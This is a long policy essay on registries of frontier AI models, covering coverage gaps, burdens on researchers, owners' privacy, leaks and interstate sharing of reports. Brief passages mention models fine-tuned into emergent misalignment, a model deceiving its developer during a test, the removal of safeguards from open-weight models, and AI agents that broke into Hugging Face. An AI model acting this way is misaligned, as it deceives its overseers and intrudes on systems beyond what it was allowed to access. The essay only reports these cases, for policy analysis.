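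The auditors also found that, for 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the systems were performing as expected. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they reported. The full Dutch text, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, adds that they had made no such assessment for a third of the high-risk systems. A complete register would have shown that these systems existed, but somebody would still have had to check whether they worked.

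The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. AI model registers that rely on developers' own assessments will have the same problem. If officials see few models labelled dangerous, they can't tell from the labels alone whether few are dangerous or whether developers have rated their own models too leniently.

The EU's database won't make registers like the Dutch one redundant. According to the Dutch data protection authority in Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, the European database concentrates on products that companies supply, whereas an algorithm register shows what an organisation uses, including algorithms that matter to citizens but fall outside the EU's definition of high-risk AI. Either list could be complete and still omit much of what the other covers.

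### Would a disclaimer be enough?

The easiest remedy is a sentence saying that registration isn't approval, but the record from the pandemic is discouraging. One set of mask certificates included a legible statement that they did not denote endorsement, and even quoted the misbranding rule. In a warning letter to the seller, the FDA (2021) objected that the text was small and easy to overlook, and it made the same complaint about a second company's certificate in another letter (FDA, 2021). These were officials' judgements rather than experiments on buyers, but a large logo plausibly makes more of an impression than small print beneath it.

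A disclaimer is more likely to work if it is part of the claim. Larkspur's website could say, in a single sentence and one size of type, "Larkspur has filed its contact details with New York State, which has not tested Finch". Legislators could require wording like this and, as with medical devices, ban anything that implies approval, but they would then need somebody to look for violations.

Even the best wording helps only the people who read it, and officials can't learn from it how many models are missing from the list or whether the entries are true.

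### Spot checks and dates

Officials could check a random sample of entries for accuracy. The FDA's China office does something similar for medical devices. Every month it contacts newly registered Chinese factories to confirm that they make devices, intend to ship them to the United States and are located where they said. This catches false addresses, but a factory with an accurate entry can still make faulty masks.

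An AI registrar could go further by asking for computing bills or rerunning a few of the reported tests. If it checked 10 of 80 entries a year at random, any false entry would have a one-in-eight chance of being checked. That chance is low, but it might worry a company facing a large fine. Random selection would also let officials estimate how many of the unchecked entries were wrong, which they can't do if they check only companies they already suspect.

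The registrar should say which facts it has checked in which entries. Otherwise, a headline about government spot checks could make people trust the other 70 entries more, even though nobody has checked them.

Every entry should also show when the developer last confirmed it. An entry could be up to six months old under the 2024 design, and almost two years old in New York. A date takes almost no effort to add, and readers could use it to see whether an entry describes the model before or after its latest round of training.

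Edelman's data suggest that a label can keep its reputation after the sites that hold it get worse. None of the 61 sites that held TRUSTe's seal in July 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 holders in January 2006 were. (The earlier figure of 5.4 per cent covers only seal-holders among popular sites.) He judged past members by their recent behaviour, so the trend is only approximate. Still, a user who had learned to trust the seal in 1998 would have had no warning that its holders had changed.

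### Estimating what is missing

A registrar can also publish an estimate of how many models should be on the list but aren't. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. To use this method, a registrar would need a second list compiled independently, for example from the catalogues of cloud companies.

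Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the register has 80 models and the cloud catalogues contain 50 that meet the same threshold, 40 of which are on the register. If the catalogues are a fair sample, the register covers four-fifths of the models that meet the threshold. The total is then about 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100, so about 20 models are missing from the register.

The sample probably won't be fair, because a developer that avoids the register may also stay out of public catalogues, and a model a company uses only internally will be on neither list. The method would then underestimate the total and make the register look more complete than it was. The registrar should call that estimate a minimum and separately list the groups the law leaves out, such as models below the compute threshold.

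Even a rough minimum would help an official decide whether to look beyond the register. A rise in the number would embarrass the registrar, so a legislature that wanted an honest figure could have independent auditors produce it, as happened in the Netherlands.

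## Does registration burden or stigmatise legitimate research?

The simplest way to fill the gaps in a register is to require more people to file, and many of those added next would be researchers. Critics worry that researchers would lose time to forms, or drop useful projects that might get them into trouble. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful work or speech because a rule makes it burdensome, risky or suspect.

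Registration can burden a researcher in four ways. Somebody has to collect and file the facts. The project may have to wait for officials or the university's own lawyers. The researcher may fear a penalty for an honest mistake. Finally, stigma can attach to a listed model if people take the register for a list of dangerous models, or to an unlisted one if they suspect its developer of hiding it. A shorter form saves time but does little to reduce fear or stigma.

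### Who has to file today?

The argument usually concerns five groups, and few of their members have to register anything under the rules now in force.

| Group | New York's register of developers | EU notification | China's generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | No known university model is above 10^26 operations | Not if the model is solely for research | Only if they offer a service to the public |
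| Small open-source teams | Not if group revenue is $500 million or less | Only above 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates the model | Only if they offer a service to the public |
| People who fine-tune others' models | Not unless they use more than 10^26 operations themselves | Only if the original has systemic risk and the change takes over a third of its compute | Only if they offer the result to the public |
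| Builders of biological models | No, because the models are too small and specialised | Probably not, because the models aren't general-purpose | Rarely, because few such models could shape opinion |
| Safety researchers who train harmful traits into models | As for fine-tuning | As for fine-tuning, with a research exclusion | Only if they offer the result to the public |

In New York, academic researchers avoid registration mainly because their models fall below the compute threshold. The state's academic exception, as published by the New York State Senate, covers accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also covers Empire AI, a consortium through which the state's universities share a large computer. The exception therefore covers academic research at Columbia but not at Stanford. The revenue test wouldn't exempt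 Stanford either, because the university takes in billions of dollars a year. If Stanford trained a model above the compute threshold and offered it to people in New York, it would have to register.

The EU's AI Act excludes AI built and used solely for scientific research, along with most testing before a product reaches the market. It also relieves open-source developers of some duties, but this relief doesn't extend to the models and systems that require notification or registration. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence can skip most of the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk, and only models with systemic risk require notification. The Act also exempts most open-source systems, but not high-risk ones, which the EU's database mainly covers.

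If someone who fine-tunes a model in Europe doesn't know how much compute the original took, the Commission's guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Passing the lower limit brings paperwork but doesn't require notification. A university group that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens uses about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the lower limit.

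China's exclusion for generative AI that isn't offered to the public covers universities and research institutes as well as companies, but a project could lose it by putting a demonstration of a new model online for others to try, as researchers often do. A Chinese university's public chatbot would probably need the same filing as a company's.

Safety researchers need to be able to make models misbehave. In 2025, for example, Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned existing models to write computer code with hidden security flaws, and found that some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Experiments like this use a tiny fraction of the compute set by any current threshold. New York's Act also doesn't require a covered developer to report that a model deceived it during a test designed to bring out deception, because the Act doesn't count that as a critical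 safety incident.

Even people the law doesn't cover may have to spend time confirming that it doesn't. National Law Review tells businesses that merely buying an AI product doesn't make them frontier developers, but that fine-tuning and other changes to a model "require closer assessment". A graduate student, unlike a company, probably can't afford a lawyer to make that assessment.

### If the thresholds fell

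A general compute threshold would have to fall far to cover many universities. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and their national supercomputing centre released an open model called Apertus. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. New York could cut its threshold to the EU's 10^25 and still not cover Apertus. A threshold of 10^24 would cover it, and New York's academic exception does not extend to Swiss universities. At 10^23, a model with only 7 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens, and the register would start to fill with academic and start-up projects.

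Builders of biological models are much closer to having to file, because McKernon and colleagues set their lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP partly with such models in mind. In February 2025 the non-profit Arc Institute released Evo 2, a model of DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, which took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 20 times the proposed threshold. The developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. This precaution would not have exempted them from filing, but they could have described it in the entry.

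The lower threshold also applies to models that someone has shown to make cyber-attacks easier, and many open-weight models exceed it before fine-tuning. A safety researcher who removed the safeguards from one and showed that the result could help an attacker would have to register before publishing it. Someone who published the same model without testing it would not have to register, so the rule gives people a small reason not to look for dangers.

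Fees could hurt small teams more than paperwork would. New York divides the cost of its scheme among registered developers. Suppose the scheme cost $5 million a year and ten developers split it equally (both figures are invented). Each would pay $500,000. A company with more than $500 million in revenue could easily afford that, but most laboratories could not. McKernon and colleagues warn regulators not to overload start-ups as more of them become able to train large models. To heed that warning, New York would have to change its fee along with its threshold.

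Researchers may also fear a law that does not apply to them. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, far beyond any university's budget. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, nevertheless argued that it would damage academic research, partly because companies afraid of liability might stop releasing the open models that academics depend on. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have imposed safety duties and legal liability, so the reaction to it is weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a short registration form. There seems to be no survey of AI researchers from 2025 or 2026 on whether registration has changed their work, and so few of them have had to register that the answers would mostly be predictions.

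### What happened to research on dangerous pathogens

Microbiologists have dealt with registration for much longer. Since 1997, American laboratories that ship or receive certain dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents, have had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2001, somebody killed five people by sending anthrax spores through the US mail. Congress then extended registration to every laboratory that merely possessed select agents, and added background checks and security rules.

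Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They counted papers and authors, traced which institutions published together, and divided the number of papers by the research funding. They excluded papers the rules would not have affected, such as review articles, and analysed work with live pathogens separately. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

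After 2002, scientists published more papers a year on both pathogens and more institutions took part, but each paper cost much more. The table gives the averages that Morse (2015) reports in *Pathogen Security* and the cost per paper that they imply.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
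| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

If *Klebsiella* research shows what would have happened without the new rules, the rules made an anthrax paper cost about 3.7 times as much and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times as much.

I doubt *Klebsiella* is such a good guide. Annual biodefence spending at the main federal funder of infectious-disease research rose about eightfold within a few years of the anthrax letters, and a field that receives money so quickly may spend much of it on buildings and equipment before it publishes any papers. Morse adds that Dias and colleagues did not allow for changes in the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or universities' growing habit of charging salaries to research grants. The last should have affected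 *Klebsiella* research too. Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that devised the original rules, so he isn't a neutral critic, but Dias and colleagues also acknowledged that their data were soft.

A bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that the study largely compares a light register with a much heavier security regime, since laboratories that shipped select agents already had to register before 2002. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that under the heavier regime, laboratories spent research money on cameras, guards and walls, and scientists had to record precise volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same room. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an army laboratory, needed about a month to get clearance for the most secure laboratory in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months to enter even the training laboratory,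 though the army had added rules of its own. A register of AI models would require no guards or walls, but it would create paperwork, and every researcher the team interviewed complained about paperwork.

The effects on collaboration were mixed. American scientists published more with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but international co-authorship on anthrax fell, though only in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules applied least directly to those researchers, so the fall could be a chilling effect, although other causes are hard to rule out in such a small field. More new authors entered pathogen research after 2002 and then left it, a pattern that Dias and colleagues did not see in the control. Morse suggests that some were students who changed subject after their degrees. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*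 (2010) reports that, despite fears, scientists did not leave the field en masse and no small group of institutions came to control it.

Surveys suggest that researchers can support a rule and still fear it. In 2004 and 2005, according to Morse, over 20 per cent of respondents thought the select agent regulations were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent had used research funds for security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent agreed that the government should regulate select agents, yet many worried that an accidental violation would harm their careers. The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review* quotes a researcher whose students were reluctant to get involved.

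Some curators reportedly destroyed collections of microbes rather than register them. Morse thinks funding problems or the cost of secure storage could explain some of the destruction. An AI laboratory might similarly delete public copies of old models that nobody is paid to look after. Other scientists would then be unable to repeat experiments on those models.

For years the same controls applied to every select agent, however dangerous. In 2010 President Barack Obama ordered officials to identify the most dangerous ones, and they later chose 13 for stricter security. *Trimming tiers* (2025) proposes experiments that would provide evidence for moving an agent to a lower tier or off the list. A way to downgrade or remove entries is more important for AI models than for microbes, because a model that was at the frontier when registered may be unremarkable two years later.

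### One email about encryption code

Programmers who publish encryption code have had a far lighter duty. The United States controls exports of encryption, and posting code on the internet can count as an export. From January 2000, after programmers had challenged the earlier licensing rules in court, they could publish open-source encryption code without a licence if they sent officials its web address or a copy. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control* explains that they could do this by email at any time up to the moment of export, and that people who later used the code did not have to send a notice. The rule caused no delay, and programmers had to report only where to find code that anyone could read.

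In March 2021 the Commerce Department stopped requiring an email notice for most published encryption code, a change that Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021) called "well-received". The Bureau of Industry and Security still requires a notice for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published.

The email took minutes to write, but a volunteer who didn't know about the rule could have broken export law by posting a weekend project without sending it. Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that published code of this kind falls outside the export rules only once its author has sent the notice. Until then, the author needs another exception or a licence to export the code anywhere except Canada.

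Supporters of registration can take some encouragement from this history. Officials ran a notice scheme for two decades without turning it back into a licence, then limited it to the unusual cases. But nobody seems to have counted how many programmers ignored the rule or decided not to publish. An AI registry based on the 2024 design would also require much more than a web address, including details that a developer may want to keep secret.

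### On the list, or missing from it

A list's name affects how people read it. The EU will publish a list of models with "systemic risk", and a university whose model appeared on it would have to explain this to its funders. New York's term, "large frontier developer", sounds almost complimentary. A registrar could choose a neutral title such as "register of large models" and print the compute threshold beside each entry to show why the model was listed. I expect this would help a little, but it can't remove the stigma entirely, because readers can work out why the threshold exists.

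Registration can also make researchers easier to suspect. During the anthrax investigation, the FBI asked the CDC for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium, especially the strain in the letters. Morse notes that the list was probably incomplete, because only laboratories that had shipped or received the agent since April 1997 had to register. The registered laboratories were therefore the easiest for investigators to find. This was a sensible use of the register, and officials concluded that the spores had presumably come from a federal laboratory. But a safety group that had registered a model trained to write malicious code might expect investigators to contact it early after a cyber-attack, and that prospect would lead some groups, though not all, to choose a different experiment.

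A model's absence from the register can also look bad, whether to the police or to a business that has to check the register. Suppose a hospital is considering a small university model for sorting its letters and can't find it there. The model may be exempt, or its developers may have broken the law. The hospital has little reason to find out which, since it can buy a registered product from a large company instead.

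The registrar could publish a short test for exemption, and the university could put its answers on the model's web page. The registrar could also accept voluntary entries marked "below the threshold". But customers might start to expect these entries from everyone, and small teams would then have to file in practice.

### Exemptions and the gaps they open

AI researchers have good reasons to want an exemption for open science. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, compares published code to a biologist's lab notebook, because other scientists need it to repeat an experiment. They may also need the trained model to check that it performs as claimed. But a downloaded model can do things that a notebook can't. Shevlane, who interviewed members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, writes that AI systems travel the world with "a kind of 'diplomatic immunity'" because people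 treat them at first as scientific knowledge. A complete exemption for open models would give that immunity legal force for models that nobody can recall after release.

Exempting institutions creates a different gap. New York's academic exception exempts qualifying research from the whole Act, including the duty to report incidents. If a thief stole the weights of an exempt university's frontier model and someone died as a result, the Act would not require the university to tell the state. A company could also pay an exempt university to train a model and describe the project as academic research. The exception applies only "to the extent" that the university is doing such research, so officials could object, but only if they knew about the project.

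Other exclusions invite similar manoeuvres:

- A firm could split a large modification into stages, or among several companies, so that each stays below a third of the original compute.
- A developer could give thousands of customers early access and call it an evaluation, since New York doesn't treat access primarily for evaluation as deployment.
- A commercial laboratory in Europe could describe a product under development as pure research until just before its launch.

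Officials could challenge all three, and the third may be harmless if the developer notifies them before the public gets access. A legislature could also narrow research exemptions without making them much less useful. It could excuse research models from registration while they stay inside the laboratory, and ask for a one-page notice before release for those above the threshold. Incident reporting could apply throughout. Most academic projects would never file anything, but a university that trained a frontier model would have to report the same emergencies as a company.

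### Honest mistakes and shared filings

A safe harbour legally protects people from a penalty if they follow certain steps. New York has a small one, which exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time from its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not cover mistakes in the registration statement, although a developer gets notice and a hearing before a fine.

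A broader version could protect a researcher who files within 30 days of learning that a model is above the threshold and who corrects errors when someone points them out. The law could also say that registering a model is not an admission that it is dangerous. These provisions would address the fear, reported by pathogen researchers, of accidentally ruining a career. But if developers could put off learning how much compute they had used, the 30-day rule would reward them for doing so. Limiting the protection to a first late filing would reduce that incentive.

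A university could also register all its projects together. Its research office could keep a list of models above the threshold and send the registrar a single update twice a year. The pathogen programme registers institutions, more than 400 of them at the end of 2012, but it also had to approve over 13,000 individuals, which an AI register would not need to do. Shevlane describes how the first author of an AI paper is often a junior researcher who did most of the painstaking labour. That person may have left by the time the second update is due, but the research office could still file it.

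People without an institution would gain nothing from this, and Shevlane points out that authors at the main AI conferences don't have to belong to a university. A website that distributes weights could help them by adding the registrar's questions to its upload form and sending the registrar a copy of the answers.

A research office may also be stricter than the registrar. The university would pay any fine, while the office would get little credit for a successful project, so its staff might delay a release until they had checked every answer. The researcher would then need the university's permission, even though the state required none. A legislature could discourage this by letting the office file an incomplete entry on time and finish it later.

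## Whose private or secret information does a registry hold, and how safe is it?

Anyone who files an entry, such as a university research office or a company's lawyers, gives up some control over the facts in it. These facts fall into three groups. Personal data are about identifiable people, such as a developer's owners and staff. Trade secrets are worth money because rivals don't know them. Security-sensitive facts could help someone steal a model, sabotage a data centre or plan an attack.

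| Fact | Where officials ask for it | Kind | Who could be harmed if it got out | What officials need it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' names | New York | Personal, sometimes a trade secret | The owners, and a company that wants to hide who funds it | To learn who controls the developer and whose revenue counts |
| Contacts' names and details | New York, 2024 design | Personal | The staff, and the company if an impostor uses the details | To reach somebody quickly |
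| Model size and training compute | 2023 and 2024 designs; EU (compute) | Trade secret | The developer | To check thresholds and forecast |
| Architecture or training methods | 2023 and 2024 designs | Trade secret, sometimes security-sensitive | The developer, and the public if a hostile state catches up faster | To tell which models might share a fault |
| Results of safety tests | 2024 design, federal order of 2023 | Security-sensitive | The public | To warn likely targets of an attack |
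| Location of large computing clusters | Federal order of 2023 | Security-sensitive | The operator and its staff | To find large training runs |

New York asks for more personal data than the 2024 American design, which has no field for owners.

### Owners, past and present

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a share of a company, even if the company's books show only a fund or a holding company. If a developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, section 1428, as the New York State Senate publishes it, requires the developer to list every person or entity that beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of the developer, or did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50 per cent or more, so it will often have nobody to name. The difference is partly justified, because US securities law already requires most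 people who acquire over 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it publicly.

Suppose an early investor held 6 per cent of Larkspur, the imaginary Texas developer, and her stake fell to 4 per cent in June 2027 because the company issued new shares. She would then count as a former owner, even though she had sold no shares. If Larkspur filed in January 2027 and renewed every second January, she would appear as a former owner in its 2029 and 2031 statements but not in its 2033 statement. The old statements would still contain her name, and section 1428 sets no date for deleting them.

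The clause is also poorly drafted. It covers former holders of an interest in "such owner or its predecessors", although the rest of the sentence is about the developer. Read literally, it could require Larkspur to trace the past shareholders of its own shareholders. DIGIT, the New York office that runs the register, presumably wants only the developer's former owners, and could say so on its form.

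Officials have fair reasons to ask about current owners. They may want to know whether a foreign government has a large stake in a developer, and they need to identify affiliates to apply the $500 million revenue test. The statute gives no reason for requiring five years of former owners. The list could expose somebody who transferred shares to a relative just before the filing, but one or two years of former owners would reveal most such transfers.

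The three contacts are probably at less risk than the owners, since many will be lawyers or managers whose names are already on the company's website. The main danger is impersonation. A thief who knew all three names could write to the second contact, claim to be from DIGIT and say the first hadn't replied to a request for the company's latest risk assessment. Staff could prevent this by calling DIGIT back on a published number.

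### Could a journalist ask for the list?

Section 1428 keeps contact details off the list of developers that DIGIT must publish, but it doesn't mention owners. This may be because a list of developers wouldn't include owners anyway. Or the legislature may have named the only thing it wanted withheld, leaving DIGIT free to publish the rest. The first reading seems more natural, but it only settles what goes on the website.

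Anyone can also request state records under New York's Freedom of Information Law. Since 1977, the law has presumed that every record is open unless an exemption applies, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Section 1422, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), exempts some of the documents that frontier developers send to DIGIT, including reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of the catastrophic risks of internal use. It doesn't mention the disclosure statement, so whether the owners' names, and arguably even the contacts' details, stay private depends on the law's general exemptions.

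Three of those could apply. An agency may withhold a record if disclosing it would be an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy, would reveal trade secrets or seriously harm a company's competitive position, or could endanger someone's life or safety. An owner who had received credible threats would have a good case under the third.

The privacy exemption is less certain. Section 89 of the state's Public Officers Law, in the New York State Senate's *General provisions relating to access to records; certain cases*, gives examples of unwarranted invasions of privacy. Two of these are disclosing personal information reported in confidence and disclosing information that would cause hardship if released, but both apply only when the information isn't relevant to the agency's work. Owners' names would probably fit neither example, because the law requires DIGIT to collect them. The list isn't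 exhaustive, though, so a court could still decide that an individual's investments were private. An investment fund could not claim personal privacy and would have to rely on commercial harm.

Larkspur could protect itself by asking for a trade-secret exception, in writing and with reasons, when it files. DIGIT would then have to store the information apart from its other records. If a journalist later requested it, Larkspur would have ten business days from DIGIT's notice to argue its case, and DIGIT would normally decide within seven business days after that. Either Larkspur or the journalist could appeal and then go to court. There, DIGIT would have to prove that the exemption applied if it had withheld the information, and Larkspur would have to prove that it was entitled to secrecy if DIGIT had decided to release it.

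Owners therefore have some protection, but they can't know in advance how a dispute would end. The legislature could fix this by adding a sentence to section 1428 that exempts the names of individuals from disclosure but not those of funds and companies. This would let the public see most institutional investors without publishing a list of rich people.

### Luxembourg's register of owners

European governments have already argued over who may read such lists. A 2018 directive against money laundering required every EU country to let any member of the public look up a company's beneficial owners, usually people holding more than 25 per cent of the company. Each entry had to give at least the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and size of the holding.

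Two cases from Luxembourg reached the EU Court of Justice as *WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers*. WM, a company owner, said that he often travelled to unstable countries and that publication put him at risk of kidnapping. On 22 November 2022 the court struck down general public access for the whole EU.

The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a legitimate aim and that open registers could help. But it found a serious interference with the rights to private life and data protection, because anyone could use the entries to build a picture of a person's wealth, and nobody could control the copies. The EU also had a less intrusive option, since an earlier directive had opened the registers to people with a "legitimate interest". The European Commission defended the change partly by saying that this phrase was hard to define, but the court replied that this difficulty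 did not justify giving everyone access. The court also found it insufficient that countries could make readers register online and could hide some owners in exceptional cases.

Luxembourg and several other countries closed their public registers within days. Journalists had reason to object, because in 2021 reporters had used Luxembourg's register for OpenLux, an investigation into who owned the country's companies, without having to tell an official which owners interested them. The court did recognise that the press and campaigners against money laundering have a legitimate interest.

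A directive adopted in 2024 turned this into a right of access, which countries had to provide by July 2026. The right covers journalists, academics and campaigners who work on financial crime, as well as people who are about to do business with a company. Registrars must record who has looked at an entry, and an owner can ask to see that record, but it must not identify journalists or campaigners. DIGIT could take the same approach for customers who want to know who owns an AI developer before signing a contract.

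The ruling doesn't bind New York. But its reasoning would be hard to rebut if the state published the names of developers' owners, because DIGIT can investigate those owners without disclosing their names.

### The federal duty that shrank

The United States kept its own register of owners confidential from the start. The Corporate Transparency Act, which began to apply in January 2024, required an estimated 32 million companies to tell the Treasury about anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of the company or had substantial control over it. The filing included each person's date of birth and home address, and a copy of an identity document. The Act mainly targeted shell companies, which exist mostly on paper and can be used to hide money. It exempted companies with an American office, more than 20 full-time staff in the country and over $5 million in revenue, so Larkspur would almost certainly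 never have had to file.

In March 2025, after months of lawsuits, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States and every American owner, citing mainly the burden on small businesses. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, and only about owners who weren't American.

New York is the only state with a law modelled on the federal one, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Its LLC Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, covers limited liability companies. Since the federal change, it mainly identifies the foreign owners of foreign companies. New York will therefore collect the names of people who own 5 per cent of an American AI developer, but not the name of an American shell company's sole owner.

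Information collected for one purpose can also be used for others. A 2016 Treasury rule requires banks to identify the owners of companies that open accounts, to help detect money laundering. On 17 November 2026 the Treasury proposed to confirm that banks may ask about those owners' immigration status and permission to work. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns that a later government might examine whether banks had passed on such information to help immigration enforcement. Section 1428 doesn't limit what the state may do with a developer's list of owners, and if a legislature added a limit, a later one could remove it.

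### California's gun owners

On 27 June 2022, California's Department of Justice launched a website with statistics on firearms. Staff had built its charts from individual records and left those records attached, so visitors could download them. The records covered about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns between 2011 and 2021. They included names, home addresses and dates of birth, and some showed a criminal history.

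The department took the site down in less than a day, but by then people at 507 internet addresses had downloaded confidential data 2,734 times. Outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had released the records on purpose. They blamed the exposure on poor training, a lack of expertise with the software and weak supervision.

A register of frontier developers will contain far fewer people. New York might have a few dozen developers, each with at most a few dozen owners and contacts. The cause of the leak still matters, because DIGIT also has to publish one part of its filings and withhold another. If it generated the public list from the full database, a wrong setting could expose the owners. Copying the developers' names into a separate file would remove that risk and take almost no work.

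People whose information is exposed in such a leak might get little help from the state. Bot Mutiny notes that New York's Act gives nobody a right to sue under it, although it doesn't address suits under other laws.

Thieves also go after government files deliberately. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system American companies use to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and took earnings announcements that the companies had not yet released. The commission later charged traders with making at least $4.1 million by dealing in the shares before the news came out. Traders could profit in the same way from knowing an unreleased model's size or test scores.

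### One file on every frontier model

Some critics object to keeping central files at all. They argue that a thief who broke into the registry would get every developer's secrets at once, and that the registry may have weaker defences than the companies.

McKernon and colleagues take this danger seriously and list the people with access to a model or its training data as possible targets for harm or theft. An attacker could learn from test results how to misuse a model or get round its safeguards. Technical details could also speed up a race in which developers neglect safety to be first.

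How much a thief would gain from a registry depends on which information they stole. Under both American designs the developer keeps the weights, so nobody could steal a working model from the registry. A rival could use a model's size and compute to plan, but wouldn't learn from them how to get the same results. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs planning permission and a lot of electricity, though outsiders may not know which models a company trains there. Test results are the most dangerous information to lose, because they might describe a way past a model's safeguards that the developer hasn't yet fixed, and an attacker could use it the same day.

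The registry could hold less of this. McKernon and colleagues already leave out data-centre locations. A developer could also tick a range for compute instead of giving an exact figure. Larkspur's model, Finch, took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so Larkspur could tick "10^26 to 3 × 10^26". Officials would still know that Finch was above New York's threshold and could count the models in each range. They would find it harder to check whether the reported compute was consistent with the number of parameters and tokens.

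Test results could be split in a similar way. The registry might record that a model can help a beginner attack a company network, while the developer keeps the prompts that showed this at its office, where officials could read them. A slow or hostile developer could delay access in an emergency, so the law would need to set a deadline.

The registry could also publish some fields and protect others, as the EU's chemicals register does. McKernon and colleagues also cite the FDA, which publishes basic information on approved drugs but keeps companies' proprietary details private. The International Atomic Energy Agency restricts most of its database of the quantities and locations of nuclear material to authorised staff and member states. McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments protect the confidential part of an AI registry by looking to international standards such as ISO/IEC 27001,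 which sets requirements for managing information security.

Deleting old material would also limit the damage from a theft. Once a developer has fixed a weakness, the registry rarely needs instructions for exploiting it. Officials do need several years of compute figures to see a trend. The developer could keep the original test report if a lawsuit might require it.

The registrar should also log every time an official opens a file. A log would help catch an employee who looked up owners out of curiosity or copied files for a future employer. It wouldn't have prevented California's leak, because the department itself put the records online.

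McKernon and colleagues also see it as an advantage that a private register attracts less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers. This would make the register easier to set up, but outsiders would find it harder to learn that officials had lost a file or never opened it. A registrar could publish how often staff consulted the files, and disclose any breach, without revealing the files' contents.

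### Sharing reports between states

A file becomes harder to protect when several governments hold copies. California already requires frontier developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, and Infobae reports that a similar Illinois law will take effect at the start of 2027. A company that operates in both states could send each of them a report on the same event.

Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, so it could build on existing arrangements. Narayan is most concerned about models that companies run internally, which can be more advanced than their public products and have fewer safeguards. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in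 July 2026 were mostly copies of an unreleased research model.

New York's law already allows for this. Under section 1422, as the New York State Senate publishes it, DIGIT may send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to other governmental bodies. When it does, it may consider trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity and national security, but it doesn't have to. The clause doesn't mention disclosure statements, so it isn't clear that Narayan's plan would extend to owners' names.

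The platform would let New York alert an official in Illinois to a dangerous flaw, and the official could warn local hospitals before the developer's own report arrived. It would also be safer than emailing attachments. But every state that joined would add people who could open the files, and a thief would only need a password from the state with the weakest security.

Differences between states' public records laws would also cause problems. Section 1422 requires New York to restrict reports on internal use to authorised staff, and it keeps a report exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law after DIGIT sends it to another body. But that exemption doesn't apply to Illinois's public records law, so a journalist might be able to get a report from Illinois that New York would withhold. States could agree in writing to ask only for reports that their own laws let them protect. They could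 also share a two-line warning first and the full report only on request.

Readers can identify a company even from a report that doesn't name it. From 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information on incidents. If only eight developers had registered and one had been in the news over a stolen model, a reader could easily guess which company the entry on stolen weights described. DIGIT could combine rare kinds of incident into broader categories, but legislators would then learn less from the report.

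### Developers who don't use their names

Some programmers publish their work under a pseudonym. Nobody has established who wrote the original Bitcoin software. People who alter open-weight models often release the results under a pseudonym too. Some live under governments that punish dissent, some don't want their employer to know about a hobby, and some expect harassment over a controversial model. Others want to avoid a copyright lawsuit or the police.

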